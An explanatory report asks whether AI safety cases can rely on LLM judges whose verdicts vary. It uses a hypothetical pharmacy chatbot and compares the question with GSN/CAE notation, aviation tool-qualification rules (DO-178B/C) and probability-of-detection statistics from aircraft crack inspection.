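# Can a safety case rest on evaluators that do not always give the same answer?

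## Safety cases, language-model judges and repeatable evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, and a regulator, a customer or an internal board decides whether to accept it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal start of the practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. It has since spread to aerospace, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Under a safety-case regime, the developer chooses the evidence and has to persuade a sceptical reader that it is enough, whereas a prescriptive standard fixes in advance which tests a product must pass. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments about security or any other property.

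AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, began using safety cases for the most advanced AI models in 2024. It works from the definition in the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case". Much of the evidence about AI systems now comes from other AI systems. A developer who wants to know how often a chatbot gives harmful answers can rarely pay people to read all of them, so a second language model, known as an LLM judge, grades them. Its verdict on the same answer may change from run to run, or when someone rephrases its instructions, so it is not obvious that a safety case can rest on such a judge.

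### A chatbot claim in two notations

Safety cases often present their argument as a diagram. The most common diagram language is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. By 2014, three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN, according to figures that Feakins and colleagues cite. GSN's reference document is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), written by a group within the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body.

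In an invented example, a pharmacy puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about over-the-counter medicines, and its safety case claims that harmful answers occur in fewer than 1% of requests. To support this claim, the pharmacy draws 2,000 past requests at random, has the chatbot answer them and has an LLM judge grade the answers. The judge flags 8 answers (0.4%) as harmful. If every verdict is right, the long-run rate is below 0.72% with 95% confidence. The example uses all six main elements of GSN.

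| Element | Role | In the chatbot's safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | "Harmful answers occur in fewer than 1% of requests" |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it | "Argument by appeal to a test on a random sample of requests" |
| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence | "Judge's verdicts on 2,000 answers" |
| Context | The scope of a claim, or the meaning of its terms | "Requests that customers type in English on the pharmacy's website" |
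| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | "Customers will go on asking the same kinds of question" |
| Justification | The reason for a claim's wording or for the choice of approach | "The pharmacy's clinical board set the limit at 1%" |

Arrows join the elements. In this case they lead from the strategy to two lower goals: that the 2,000 requests are a fair sample of what customers ask, and that fewer than 1% of the 2,000 answers were harmful. The judge's verdicts support the claim about the answers, and a sampling report would support the claim about the requests.

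This argument skips a step. SCSC recommends that the goal directly above a solution assert a property of the evidence itself, which here would be "The judge flagged 8 of 2,000 answers". Getting from that goal to "fewer than 1% of the 2,000 answers were harmful" requires an unstated claim, that the judge's flags match the harm. SCSC's guidance calls such gaps "leaps of faith", and the fix is to add the missing goal to the diagram.

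The other common notation is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the British safety consultancy Adelard. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false. The pharmacy's 1% statement is the claim, and the judge's log is the evidence. The argument linking them is that the sample is random, the judge graded every answer, and the share it flagged is low enough to leave a margin below 1%. CAE has no separate box for context, which goes into the text of the claim.

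Practitioners disagree about how necessary the argument element of CAE is. NASA's *Claim-Argument-Evidence Notation Arguments*, a guide that follows Adelard's definitions, treats it as optional though often good practice. Feakins and colleagues are stricter, and criticise a published AI safety case for giving no argument to connect its evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. The stricter view seems right for a judged test, because the safety case has to include reasons for trusting the judge, and in CAE those belong in the argument.

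### How a judge reaches a verdict

The pharmacy's judge receives one block of text containing the grading instructions ("Reply yes if a customer who followed this answer could come to harm"), the customer's request, the chatbot's answer and an instruction to give a verdict in a fixed form. The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many judges write a few lines of reasoning before the verdict. A short program then picks out the verdict and adds it to the tally. More elaborate judges work through a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points, and the program adds up the points.

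A judge configuration consists of the judge model and its version, the exact prompt, the sampling settings and the rule for combining repeated verdicts. Two developers who both report that "an LLM judge found 0.4% harmful" may have used very different configurations.

**Token sampling** is the best-known source of variation. At each step the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

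p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

It then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the score for "yes" exceeds the score for "no" by 1, and no other token is possible. The judge writes "yes" 73% of the time at *T* = 1 and 88% of the time at *T* = 0.5. As *T* approaches 0, the probability of drawing the top-scoring token approaches 1. A judge that reasons before it answers makes hundreds of such draws, and one different word near the start can change the reasoning that follows.

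**Rounding** causes some variation even at temperature 0. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, while 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0. The processors that run language models split long sums into pieces, and the split can depend on how many other customers' requests are in the queue at that moment. A different split can change the last digits of the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. This changes which token is chosen only when two scores are nearly equal, but a long reply contains many tokens, and a single swap can change the rest of the text. Operators with their own hardware can run software that keeps the order of additions fixed, but customers of hosted models usually cannot. Some providers also do not let customers set the temperature of their reasoning models.

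**Prompt wording** can change a language-model judge's verdict even when no randomness is involved. "Reply yes if a customer who followed this answer could come to harm" and "If following this answer could harm a customer, reply yes" mean the same thing to a person, but they are different inputs to the model and produce different scores, so answers near the borderline can get different verdicts. Because each wording may give stable results, a developer can rerun one prompt a thousand times without seeing the problem. Researchers have measured how much a safety score varies across a dozen wordings of one prompt.

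**Silent updates** occur when a provider changes a model, or the software that runs it, without changing the product name. A safety case is particularly exposed to these updates because it has to last a long time. Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers in established industries keep the case current from the start of development until the system is retired, which may well be longer than any given judge model lasts.

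**Choice of judge model** also matters, but how much depends on the instructions. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had three models of increasing capability grade 490 pairs of medical answers, each with one correct answer and one containing a plausible falsehood. Under a generic rubric, some models' scores separated true answers from false ones much better than others' did. Under rubrics that listed specific facts to check, the gap between the models narrowed. A detailed rubric supplies knowledge that a weaker judge would otherwise need to have.

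| Source of variation | Does a rerun of the same configuration reveal it? | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | Yes | Lower the temperature, or grade each item several times and report the spread |
| Rounding at temperature 0 | Now and then, on close calls | Run software that fixes the order of additions |
| Prompt wording | No | Grade the same items under several rewordings |
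| Silent update | Only by comparison with saved verdicts | Use a dated model version, and regrade a fixed control set at intervals |
| Choice of judge model | No | Grade the same items with an unrelated model |

### Repeatability, wording sensitivity and accuracy

Three properties of a judge are easy to run together. *Repeatability* is the judge's agreement with itself when the same configuration grades the same item again. *Wording sensitivity* is the change in its verdicts when someone rephrases the instructions without changing their meaning. *Accuracy* is agreement with the truth, which in practice usually means agreement with careful human labels. A judge can be perfectly repeatable and wrong:

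- The chatbot tells a parent, clearly and politely, to give a child ten times the correct dose of paracetamol.
- A pharmacist labels the answer harmful.
- The judge grades the answer 100 times and returns "not harmful" 100 times.

In an example from Farrow and colleagues, a language-model grader using a single rubric gave indistinguishable scores to a safe medical answer and to one with a hundredfold dose error. They found more generally that rubrics catch the errors their writers anticipated and tend to miss the rest. In their study of 490 pairs of true and false answers, they removed the criteria that checked specific facts from the most detailed rubrics. The share of exact ties on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. Grading a tied pair again would not supply the missing criterion.

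A claim about a rate can still hold when individual verdicts vary from run to run. Suppose the pharmacy's judge never flags 1,960 of the 2,000 answers and flags each of the other 40 with probability 0.2. The pharmacy can learn very little from a single verdict on one of those 40, but the total is much steadier. It averages 8 flags with a standard deviation of about 2.5, so nearly every rerun produces between 3 and 13. The pharmacy can measure that spread and report it.

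Another judge might flag the same 8 answers on every run and never flag a safe one, yet catch only half of the harmful answers. The pharmacy could not detect these misses by rerunning the judge, because the results would be the same each time. The share of harmful answers that a judge catches is its true positive rate (TPR), and the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake is its false positive rate (FPR). With a TPR of 50% and an FPR of zero, the best estimate of the true rate of harmful answers is 0.8%, double the rate in the log. The 95% limit also doubles, from 0.72% to 1.44%, so the evidence no longer supports the claim of "fewer than 1%".

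### Do the notations assume repeatable evidence?

GSN and CAE do not seem to presuppose evidence that comes out the same every time. In the GSN standard, SCSC describes assurance arguments as "generally inductive", meaning that the premises make the conclusion probable but not certain. It also states that GSN only records an argument and does not establish that the argument is true. The wording in the standard that best supports the opposite view concerns the arrow from a goal to a solution. Whoever draws that arrow asserts that the evidence is "sufficient to establish the truth of the claim", which sounds like proof.

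SCSC sets few rules for solutions. A solution only refers to an item of evidence and makes no claim itself. In SCSC's running example, an industrial press, the item is an inspection report, so the evidence includes somebody's professional judgement. SCSC advises reviewers to check that the evidence exists and supports the claim, count the mistakes in it, and ask whether competent people reviewed it. They should also consider the experience and competence of people who produce evidence by hand, and the qualification of software tools that produce it. Tool qualification is the process by which a certifier accepts a tool's output without a separate check. The checks do not cover whether a second run would give the same result, and they all appear in the non-binding part of the standard.

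The requirement for determinism came from tool qualification. On this point SCSC cites DO-178C, the standard for aviation software, but only for its distinction between tools whose output becomes part of the finished product and tools with an ancillary role. Under the previous edition, DO-178B (1992), only deterministic tools could qualify. An engineer trained under that edition could easily mistake this certification rule for a feature of GSN.

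Some of SCSC's tests for a sufficient argument apply fairly well to a variable judge. One is robustness, or how much the conclusion depends on small changes in the evidence. In the pharmacy's test, the 95% limit stays below 1% with up to 12 flags and rises just above 1% with 13. The variable judge described above would give 13 or more flags in about 4% of reruns. A single run with 8 flags therefore looks safer than the evidence as a whole, and a reviewer who applied the robustness test would ask for the spread of results across reruns. SCSC's example of doubtful relevance is test evidence about an earlier version of some software, and the same doubt arises when the judge has changed since the test. Its warning about dependency, where two items of evidence share a flawed starting point, applies to two judges built on the same model.

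CAE is no more demanding on this point. A statement about a rate is true or false like any other, so it meets Adelard's definition of a claim even though the evidence for it is statistical. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explicitly allow claims to state probabilities and uncertainties in the later method they built on CAE. The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering. Systems and software assurance. Assurance case*, sets minimum requirements for how a case is structured and what it must contain, but expressly sets none for the quality of the contents.

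Safety-case notations such as Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) do not require evidence to be repeatable. That expectation comes from particular certification standards and from habit. Engineers have long used stress tests and fault trees as evidence, and a colleague can redo these and expect the same result. Feakins and colleagues think that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work well for AI systems, which are non-deterministic and highly uncertain. Their doubt concerns methods of analysis, and a developer could share it and still set out the argument in GSN.

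The drawback of this permissiveness is that a circle labelled "Judge's verdicts on 2,000 answers" looks the same whether the judge is excellent or useless. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists confirmation bias, assurance after the fact and paperwork for its own sake among the weaknesses of current practice, and expects better process to address them more effectively than new notations would. An LLM judge makes confirmation bias easy. A developer can try several wordings of the prompt, keep the one that produces the fewest flags, and support the solution with a genuine log, but the diagram does not show the discarded wordings.

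### Where doubt about the judge belongs

Safety engineers had a way to address this kind of doubt before LLM judges existed. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed splitting a safety case into two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its hazards. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. Safety cases that mix the two tend to ramble, and both writers and reviewers overlook the weak spots.

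They call a gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence an *assurance deficit*. They list "a faulty test oracle" among the reasons why software testing may fail to support a claim. A test oracle is whatever decides if a test result counts as a pass, so an LLM judge is one. The list also includes testers who unknowingly test a different version of the system, which is similar to what happens when the judge is silently updated.

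An *assurance claim point*, drawn as a small black square on the diagram, links the two arguments. Each square marks an assertion in the safety argument and refers the reader to the part of the confidence argument that defends it. The assertion may be that some goals are enough to support a higher one, that a piece of context is appropriate, or that an item of evidence supports a goal. For evidence, Hawkins and colleagues consider trustworthiness, meaning freedom from flaws, separately from appropriateness for the claim. SCSC adopted assurance claim points in the 2021 edition of its standard. The standard lets authors put a square on the solution, for doubts about the evidence itself, or on the arrow to it, for doubts about how the argument uses that evidence.

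The chatbot's safety case needs both squares. The square on the solution "Judge's verdicts on 2,000 answers" leads to an argument that the log is sound, and repeatability belongs in that argument. The log records the dated model version, the exact prompt and the sampling settings. The pharmacy has graded all 2,000 answers several times and reports the spread of the totals. Each month it also regrades a fixed set of old answers to check whether the provider has changed anything.

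The square on the arrow leads to an argument that the verdicts measure harm, which is where accuracy belongs. Pharmacists label a few hundred answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and comparing the two gives estimates of the judge's true and false positive rates. Sensitivity to the prompt's wording could go in either place, but it fits better on the arrow, since a flawless record of one prompt's verdicts can still be a poor measure of harm. AISI makes the related point that when a search finds no danger, as when a red team (a group that deliberately attacks a system) finds no way through, the result should be trusted only if there are positive reasons to think the search was reliable. This applies to a result of eight flags in 2,000 answers, because the judge found no harm in nearly all of the answers.

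Hawkins and colleagues remark that the integrity of evidence is generally easier to argue than its appropriateness. With LLM judges, supporting integrity takes computing time for reruns, while supporting appropriateness takes labels, which require pharmacists' working hours. A developer under pressure will therefore be tempted to argue for integrity at length and cover appropriateness in a line.

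No confidence argument removes every deficit, so the author has to show that each remaining one is tolerable, either because evidence against the claim is unlikely to exist or because the rest of the case does not depend much on that claim. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an insulin pump whose design document might contain errors introduced by a word processor. They consider this tolerable because the word processor's users have reported no such faults, and because tests on the finished pump would expose a mistake in the document.

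Suppose the pharmacy's remaining deficit is that its judge may overlook wrong doses. The results of Farrow and colleagues make it hard to argue that counter-evidence is unlikely, so the pharmacy has to rely less on the judge or gather more evidence. It could add a filter that blocks any answer naming a dose above the maximum on the packet, or stop the chatbot from answering questions about doses. Alternatively, pharmacists could read a random sample of dosage answers themselves to get evidence that does not depend on the judge, or label enough answers to show how many wrong doses the judge misses.

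## Aviation software: the rule that only deterministic tools may be qualified

Aviation has the clearest written rule against checkers whose answers vary. It comes from DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the aircraft software standard published by the American standards body RTCA. Order 8110.49, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2003), tells the agency's certification staff how to apply the standard. Its list of criteria for software tools begins "Only deterministic tools may be qualified", and the rule covers both tools that produce aircraft software and tools that check it. But the order defines determinism more loosely than most engineers would, and it allows a project to use a nondeterministic tool if something else confirms the result.

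### Which tools need qualification

Under DO-178B, qualifying a tool has to give at least as much confidence as the process that the tool replaces. FAA staff ask three questions, and a tool needs qualification only if the answer to all of them is yes:

1. Can the tool insert an error into the aircraft's software, or fail to detect one that is already there?
2. Will the tool's output go unconfirmed by any other verification activity?
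3. Does the tool eliminate, reduce or automate a process that DO-178B requires?

Projects can therefore use an unqualified tool if another activity confirms its output, and aerospace projects routinely do so. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE, gives the compiler as an example. A compiler turns source code into the program that runs on the aircraft, yet it typically needs no qualification, because tests of the finished software check its output. DO-178B allowed nondeterministic tools in aircraft projects, but applicants could not use one as "the sole evidence" that they had met an objective.

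### Why tools that check software face lighter demands

DO-178B distinguishes development tools, whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, from verification tools, which "cannot introduce errors, but may fail to detect them". One of the FAA's examples of a verification tool is a program that runs tests and decides whether each has passed, which is much the same job that an LLM judge does.

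Development tools face stricter demands than verification tools because they can do more damage. A faulty development tool, such as a code generator, can put an error into the aircraft by itself, while a faulty verification tool can only miss an error made elsewhere. A development tool must therefore meet the same objectives as the aircraft software, including tests under abnormal conditions. A verification tool only has to meet its written operational requirements under normal conditions. Seven of the 14 criteria in the order's list, including determinism, apply to both types.

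A tool's classification depends on its effect on the product, regardless of the project stage. The FAA describes a tool that adds measuring instructions to the code for a test and removes them afterwards. Engineers use it during verification, but if nobody checks the resulting code, the tool could have altered the product, so it does not count as a verification tool.

### How much variation the FAA tolerated

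Paragraph 9-6d of the order bases determinism on whether someone can establish that a tool's output is correct. A tool counts as deterministic if the applicant can show that every possible variation of its output from a given input is correct. The paragraph rejects as "too restrictive" the reading that the same apparent input must always lead to exactly the same output.

The FAA's example is a drawing tool that stores the meaning of an engineer's diagrams in data tables. The output depends on the order of the table entries, which the user does not control. Two runs may therefore produce different files, and both can be correct. This tool could be qualified under the FAA's reading but never under the restrictive one.

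The one exception is for tools that affect the final executable image (the program loaded onto the aircraft), which must still produce identical output from identical input. For all other tools, the FAA reads the rule as requiring correct output rather than repeatable output. This helps a tool with many acceptable outputs, but does very little for one that answers pass or fail, because only one of the two answers can be right.

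### What survives in DO-178C and DO-330

RTCA and EUROCAE replaced DO-178B in December 2011 with DO-178C and moved the detailed guidance on tools into a companion document, DO-330. The FAA (2013) recognised both as part of an acceptable, though not the only, way to show that aircraft software complies with its regulations. In place of the two types of tool, DO-178C has three criteria:

- **Criterion 1** covers a tool whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software and could insert an error.
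- **Criterion 2** covers a tool that automates verification and could miss an error, where the applicant also uses its results to justify dropping or reducing some other process.
- **Criterion 3** covers any other tool that could miss an error within its intended use.

Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains the difference between criteria 2 and 3. DO-178C relies on several layers of verification to catch errors. A program that checks code against a coding standard falls under criterion 3 if the applicant claims credit only for that check. If the applicant uses an analysis tool's results to justify skipping certain tests, this removes a layer of verification, and the tool falls under criterion 2.

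The criterion and the criticality of the aircraft software together determine which of five tool qualification levels (TQLs) applies to a tool. TQL-1 is the most demanding. Software is Level A if its failure could have the worst effect on the aircraft.

| Aircraft software | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Level B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
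| Level C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Level D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Most tools are at TQL-5, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software. Tools at that level have to meet 14 objectives, compared with 76 at TQL-1, and the applicant does not need records of the tool's development.

The determinism clause does not seem to have survived as an objective for tools at TQL-5. *Explicate '78*, by the NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018), rewrites DO-178C and DO-330 as assurance cases. In its argument for a TQL-5 tool, the applicant must show that the operational requirements are correct and sufficiently detailed, that the tool is installed correctly, that its outputs comply with the requirements, and that it meets the project's needs. The argument also covers configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the certifier. None of the listed objectives requires the tool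 to give the same output each time. That need not mean that the committee had become more relaxed about variation, since Pothon reports that it set out to keep the rigour for such tools unchanged.

Some recent authors still read determinism into DO-178C. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a formal software-verification tool, holds that DO-178C and similar frameworks assume a verification tool will repeat its output, and that a certificate of correctness means little unless the tool can regenerate it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that DO-178C's rules for tracing requirements through to code and back assume deterministic behaviour, though this concerns the software on the aircraft more than the tools that check it. Both readings are plausible. Passing qualification tests is good evidence about a tool's later performance only if the tool behaves in much the same way each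 time. But because DO-178C leaves the assumption unstated, an applicant could try to address it with other evidence, such as repeated trials, which DO-178B's explicit clause would not have allowed.

The order no longer contains the FAA's explanation of determinism. *Software Approval Guidelines* (FAA Order 8110.49A, 2018) removed the chapter on tools and most of the other chapters. The FAA said it had moved their topics to two advisory circulars or dropped them. The revised order still covers projects that follow DO-178B, so the old clause can still apply.

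### Can two unqualified tools replace a qualified one?

Applicants who cannot find a tool they could qualify sometimes propose using two separately developed tools and comparing the results. DO-330 mentions such "dissimilar tools" as an example of an alternative method but does not define how much credit applicants receive for using them. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) reports that the Forum for Aeronautical Software took up the question, could not easily reach a consensus and withdrew the proposed paper. By 2020 the forum was listing a topic paper on the subject. Pothon considers the benefits generally very low.

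The argument for using two tools borrows from aircraft design. Where a failure would be catastrophic, designers may sometimes build two independent items to level B instead of one to level A. Pothon objects that both items are on the aircraft, where the design can contain the failure of one. Using two tools on an engineer's workstation does not change the aircraft's design.

Pothon concludes that several unqualified criterion 3 tools earn no credit together, because each earns none alone. If a project uses two such tools, one must still reach TQL-5. Under criterion 2, Pothon thinks two tools at TQL-5 might replace one at TQL-4 for the most critical software. Under criterion 1, a project can leave a code generator unqualified if a qualified checker verifies its output. A checker that only compares two generated versions of the code is not enough, because the versions can match and still both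 depart from the requirements.

The zero in Pothon's formula refers to certification credit. Pothon accepts that a second unqualified tool may help find errors. Two tools that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same errors. Without evidence about either tool or how much their misses overlap, a certifier cannot tell which figure applies.

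Certifiers have occasionally accepted two unqualified tools for simple jobs such as comparing files. File-comparison programs are so widely used that qualifying them would probably reveal nothing new.

Pothon describes a demanding standard of independence. Each tool must be unable to alter the other's output. Their developers need to guard against common errors, for example by using separate teams and development processes, or different technical methods. The tools cannot share code libraries. Even two tools written in the same programming language may not count as independent, since an error in the compiler or interpreter could affect both.

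### Learned tools in the documents of 2025 and 2026

*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lists "AI-based tools" as a separate strand of work for 2024 to 2027, alongside the agency's rulemaking on trustworthy AI.

EASA's position on such tools is close to the FAA's 2003 position. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". Where people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool should be qualified at a level that matches the risk. The passage does not mention determinism, and it leaves open the harder problem of what evidence would qualify a tool whose output varies.

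Two forthcoming standards may fill some of that gap. ELISA, an open-source project on Linux in safety-critical systems, mentions both in its workshop slides, *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026). The slides give the end of 2026 as the planned publication date for ED-324/ARP6983, from a joint aviation group of EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE. ISO 22440, a draft standard outside aviation, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

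### Analysis: an LLM judge in three roles

These rules cover aircraft software, and no certifier has to apply them to a pharmacy's chatbot, so applying them to an LLM judge is an analogy. They are still a useful test, because the answer depends heavily on what the judge is for.

#### The judge as sole evidence

In the pharmacy's safety case, the judge's verdicts on 2,000 answers are the only evidence that fewer than 1% of answers are harmful. The judge can miss a harmful answer, nobody confirms its verdicts, and it replaces pharmacists who would otherwise read the answers. The answer to all three FAA questions is therefore yes, so the judge would need to be qualified, and under DO-178B it would have to be deterministic.

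Under the FAA's looser reading, the judge's explanations may vary from run to run, like the order of entries in the drawing tool's tables, because more than one explanation can be acceptable. Its verdicts must still stay the same, because "harmful" and "not harmful" cannot both be correct for the same answer. In the earlier example, the judge therefore breaks the rule under either reading on each of the 40 answers that it flags in some runs but not in others.

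Suppose the pharmacy now grades every answer 101 times and takes the majority verdict. If the judge flags an answer with probability 0.2 on a single run, the chance that the majority flags it is less than one in a billion. The judge is now deterministic on that answer for practical purposes, but if the answer is harmful, the judge is reliably wrong. It would satisfy the restrictive reading of determinism but fail the FAA's, and the FAA's reading seems to give the right result.

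The pharmacy could instead treat the estimated rate as the tool's output. One run might put the limit at 0.72% and the next at 0.8%, and both could be true. But a method with 95% confidence may give a false limit up to one time in 20, even with a perfect judge, and the FAA wanted every possible output to be correct. A safety case can allow for occasional false limits by including the confidence level in its claim. DO-178B's clause looks too strict in not allowing for them, since qualification aims to match the process the tool replaces. Pharmacists would not always agree about the same answers either, and aviation accepts human inspectors whose results vary.

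Under DO-178C the judge would probably fall under criterion 3 and need TQL-5. TQL-5 requires no development records, so the secrecy of a commercial model's training would not be an obstacle. Version control might be a problem, because the applicant has to identify the tool's version and make sure that the project uses only authorised releases, which would not be possible if the provider updated the model without notice. The operational requirements would also have to be specific enough to test. "Flags every answer that recommends more than the maximum dose on the packet" might be specific enough, but "flags harmful answers" is too vague.

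There is also less reason to be lenient with this judge than with an ordinary verification tool. The two-failure argument is most reassuring when errors are rare, but the pharmacy expects some harmful answers and uses the judge to count them. If the developer also trains the chatbot on the judge's verdicts, a wrong verdict can introduce an error as well as miss one. The judge then counts as a development tool under the FAA's reasoning about effects on the product.

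#### The judge as a first filter before human review

If pharmacists read all 2,000 answers and reach their own verdicts, the judge does not need to be qualified. It can sort the answers so that the pharmacists see the most suspicious ones first, but it does not reduce the number they have to read.

Most developers would want the pharmacists to read only the answers the judge flags, but the judge would still need to be qualified. The pharmacists would correct its false alarms but never see the harmful answers it missed. With the judge that catches only half of the harmful answers, the safety case would still report half the true rate. The Forum for Aeronautical Software anticipates this problem for verification tools. It says the independent check has to include "confirmation of the activity the tool is eliminating, reducing, or automating", which here means looking for harm in the answers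 the judge passed.

Pharmacists could read a random sample of the unflagged answers. If they read 300 and found nothing harmful, the rate of harmful answers among all the unflagged ones could still be almost 1%, at 95% confidence, which is nearly the pharmacy's whole limit. The safety case should present the sample as evidence of how often the judge misses harm, not as the full verification that EASA has in mind. The pharmacists should also give their verdicts before seeing the judge's, since EASA warns that people may trust an AI system's output too much.

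Pothon describes a way to expand a tool's role over time. An applicant first qualifies the tool for a limited purpose and keeps a record of its use. If the record shows that a later check never finds errors, the applicant can propose dropping that check. The pharmacy could likewise have the judge and the pharmacists evaluate the same answers for some months before reducing the pharmacists' share. The record would apply only to the judge configuration that produced it.

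#### The judge as one of two independent checks

If the other check is a pharmacist who reads every answer, or a qualified tool that covers the same errors, the judge needs no qualification because the safety case does not depend on it. The judge may still catch errors that the other check misses.

Pothon's zero applies to pairing two LLM judges. Even judges from different companies may make the same errors, so the pharmacy would have to measure how often both miss the same harmful answer before it could treat their agreement as strong evidence.

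A conventional program that compares doses with the maximum on the packet is a better tool to pair with the judge, because it works by a different method and always gives the same result for the same text. Engineers could write exact requirements for it and test it against them. But Pothon counts two tools as duplicating each other only where they verify the same thing. If an answer recommends normal doses of two medicines that are dangerous together, the dose checker finds no error, and the judge is again the only source of evidence.

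## Aircraft crack inspection: a safety argument that accepts variable inspectors

Aviation's rule on deterministic tools covers software. The technicians who check the same aircraft for cracks do not have to meet this rule, and could not meet it if they did. In nondestructive inspection, a technician looks for flaws in a part without damaging it. One common method is eddy current inspection, in which a probe senses how a crack disturbs electric currents in the metal. The same technician may find a crack one day and miss it the next. Engineers measure how often technicians miss cracks, assume that some will be missed, and schedule inspections close enough together that a later one should find a missed crack before it becomes dangerous.

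### The "Have Cracks" study

Much of the early evidence on how inspectors vary comes from a US Air Force programme nicknamed "Have Cracks, Will Travel", which ran from 1974 to 1978 according to *NDE reliability and probability of detection (POD) evolution and paradigm shift* (2014). Staff of the aircraft maker Lockheed-Georgia took fatigue-damaged pieces of aircraft structure to Air Force bases and depots, where local inspectors examined them with their usual equipment. The team then destroyed the samples to find the cracks' true locations and lengths. W. H. Lewis and colleagues published the final report in December 1978.

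Berens and Hovey (1981), in *Evaluation of NDE Reliability Characterization*, reanalysed the data, which cover about 22,000 inspections of 174 cracks. Inspectors used two or three methods on each crack, and up to 107 people examined the same crack. Longer cracks were generally easier to find, but two cracks of about the same length could have very different detection rates. Berens and Hovey attributed this to the other factors that affect an inspection, such as the operator, the surroundings, and the crack's position and orientation. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) reports a similar effect in a trial where people read images of welds. The size at which flaws became detectable ranged from 15 to 40 microns, largely because the welds varied in thickness.

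The Air Force's design handbook, on the website of the crack-growth program AFGROW, cites the 1978 study as evidence that inspection had to become more reliable. The Air Force responded by building the variation between inspectors into its calculations rather than demanding identical results from all of them.

### The probability-of-detection curve

A probability-of-detection (POD) curve gives the share of cracks of each length *a* that inspectors find. Engineers estimate it from trials on specimens with known cracks, where each inspection of a crack is either a hit or a miss. Berens and Hovey compared seven formulas on the "Have Cracks" data and chose this one:

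POD(a) = exp(α + β ln a) / (1 + exp(α + β ln a))

The two parameters set the curve's position and steepness. For one combination of structure and method, Berens and Hovey used α = −2.9 and β = 1.7, with *a* in millimetres. On that curve, inspectors find 50% of cracks 5.5 mm long, 73% at 10 mm, 90% at 20 mm and 97% at 40 mm. The curve never reaches 100%, which matches the finding that inspectors miss even some long cracks.

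To fit the curve, software picks the α and β that make the observed hits and misses most probable. Other pairs of values fit almost as well, and they show how uncertain the curve is. *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (2026), which applies the method to an AI system in place of a human inspector, keeps every pair that satisfies

2 [ℓ(best pair) − ℓ(this pair)] ≤ 5.99

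where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability of the observed results. Each remaining pair gives a curve, and the lowest of these curves at each crack length forms the lower confidence bound.

a90 is the crack length at which the best-fitting curve reaches 90%. a90/95 is the length at which the lower bound reaches 90%, so it is the crack size that inspectors find at least 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. If engineers repeated the trial many times, a90/95 would exceed the true a90 in 95% of the trials.

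The standard American guide to such trials is MIL-HDBK-1823A, the Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009). It describes the aim as finding the largest crack the system can miss, not the smallest it can find. Hit-or-miss trials need at least 60 cracked sites, and 120 give noticeably more precise results. They should also include at least three times as many uncracked sites, so that inspectors cannot do well by guessing and engineers can count false alarms. An inspector can find more cracks by reporting more sites as cracked, so *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) allows comparisons of detection rates only between methods with equal false-alarm rates.

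Much of the handbook's advice is meant to keep the trial representative of real inspections. The contractor should choose inspectors at random from everyone eligible, and it is "unacceptable" to use only the inspector known to perform best. Inspectors should not become familiar with the specimens, and nobody should tune the procedure to get a high score. After the trial, the contractor may not change the process settings without another demonstration. However, the handbook is guidance and does not itself bind contractors.

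### The 29-of-29 demonstration

The simplest demonstration uses cracks of a single length. Inspectors examine 29 specimens that each contain such a crack, mixed with uncracked ones, and find all 29 cracks. If the true POD were 90%, the chance of finding them all would be 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047, and a lower POD would make it smaller. Because this chance is under 5%, the result shows with 95% confidence that the POD is above 90%. Berens and Hovey note that 28 out of 28 is not quite enough, because 0.9²⁸ is about 0.052. If the inspectors miss one crack, they need 45 hits in 46 trials to show the same thing.

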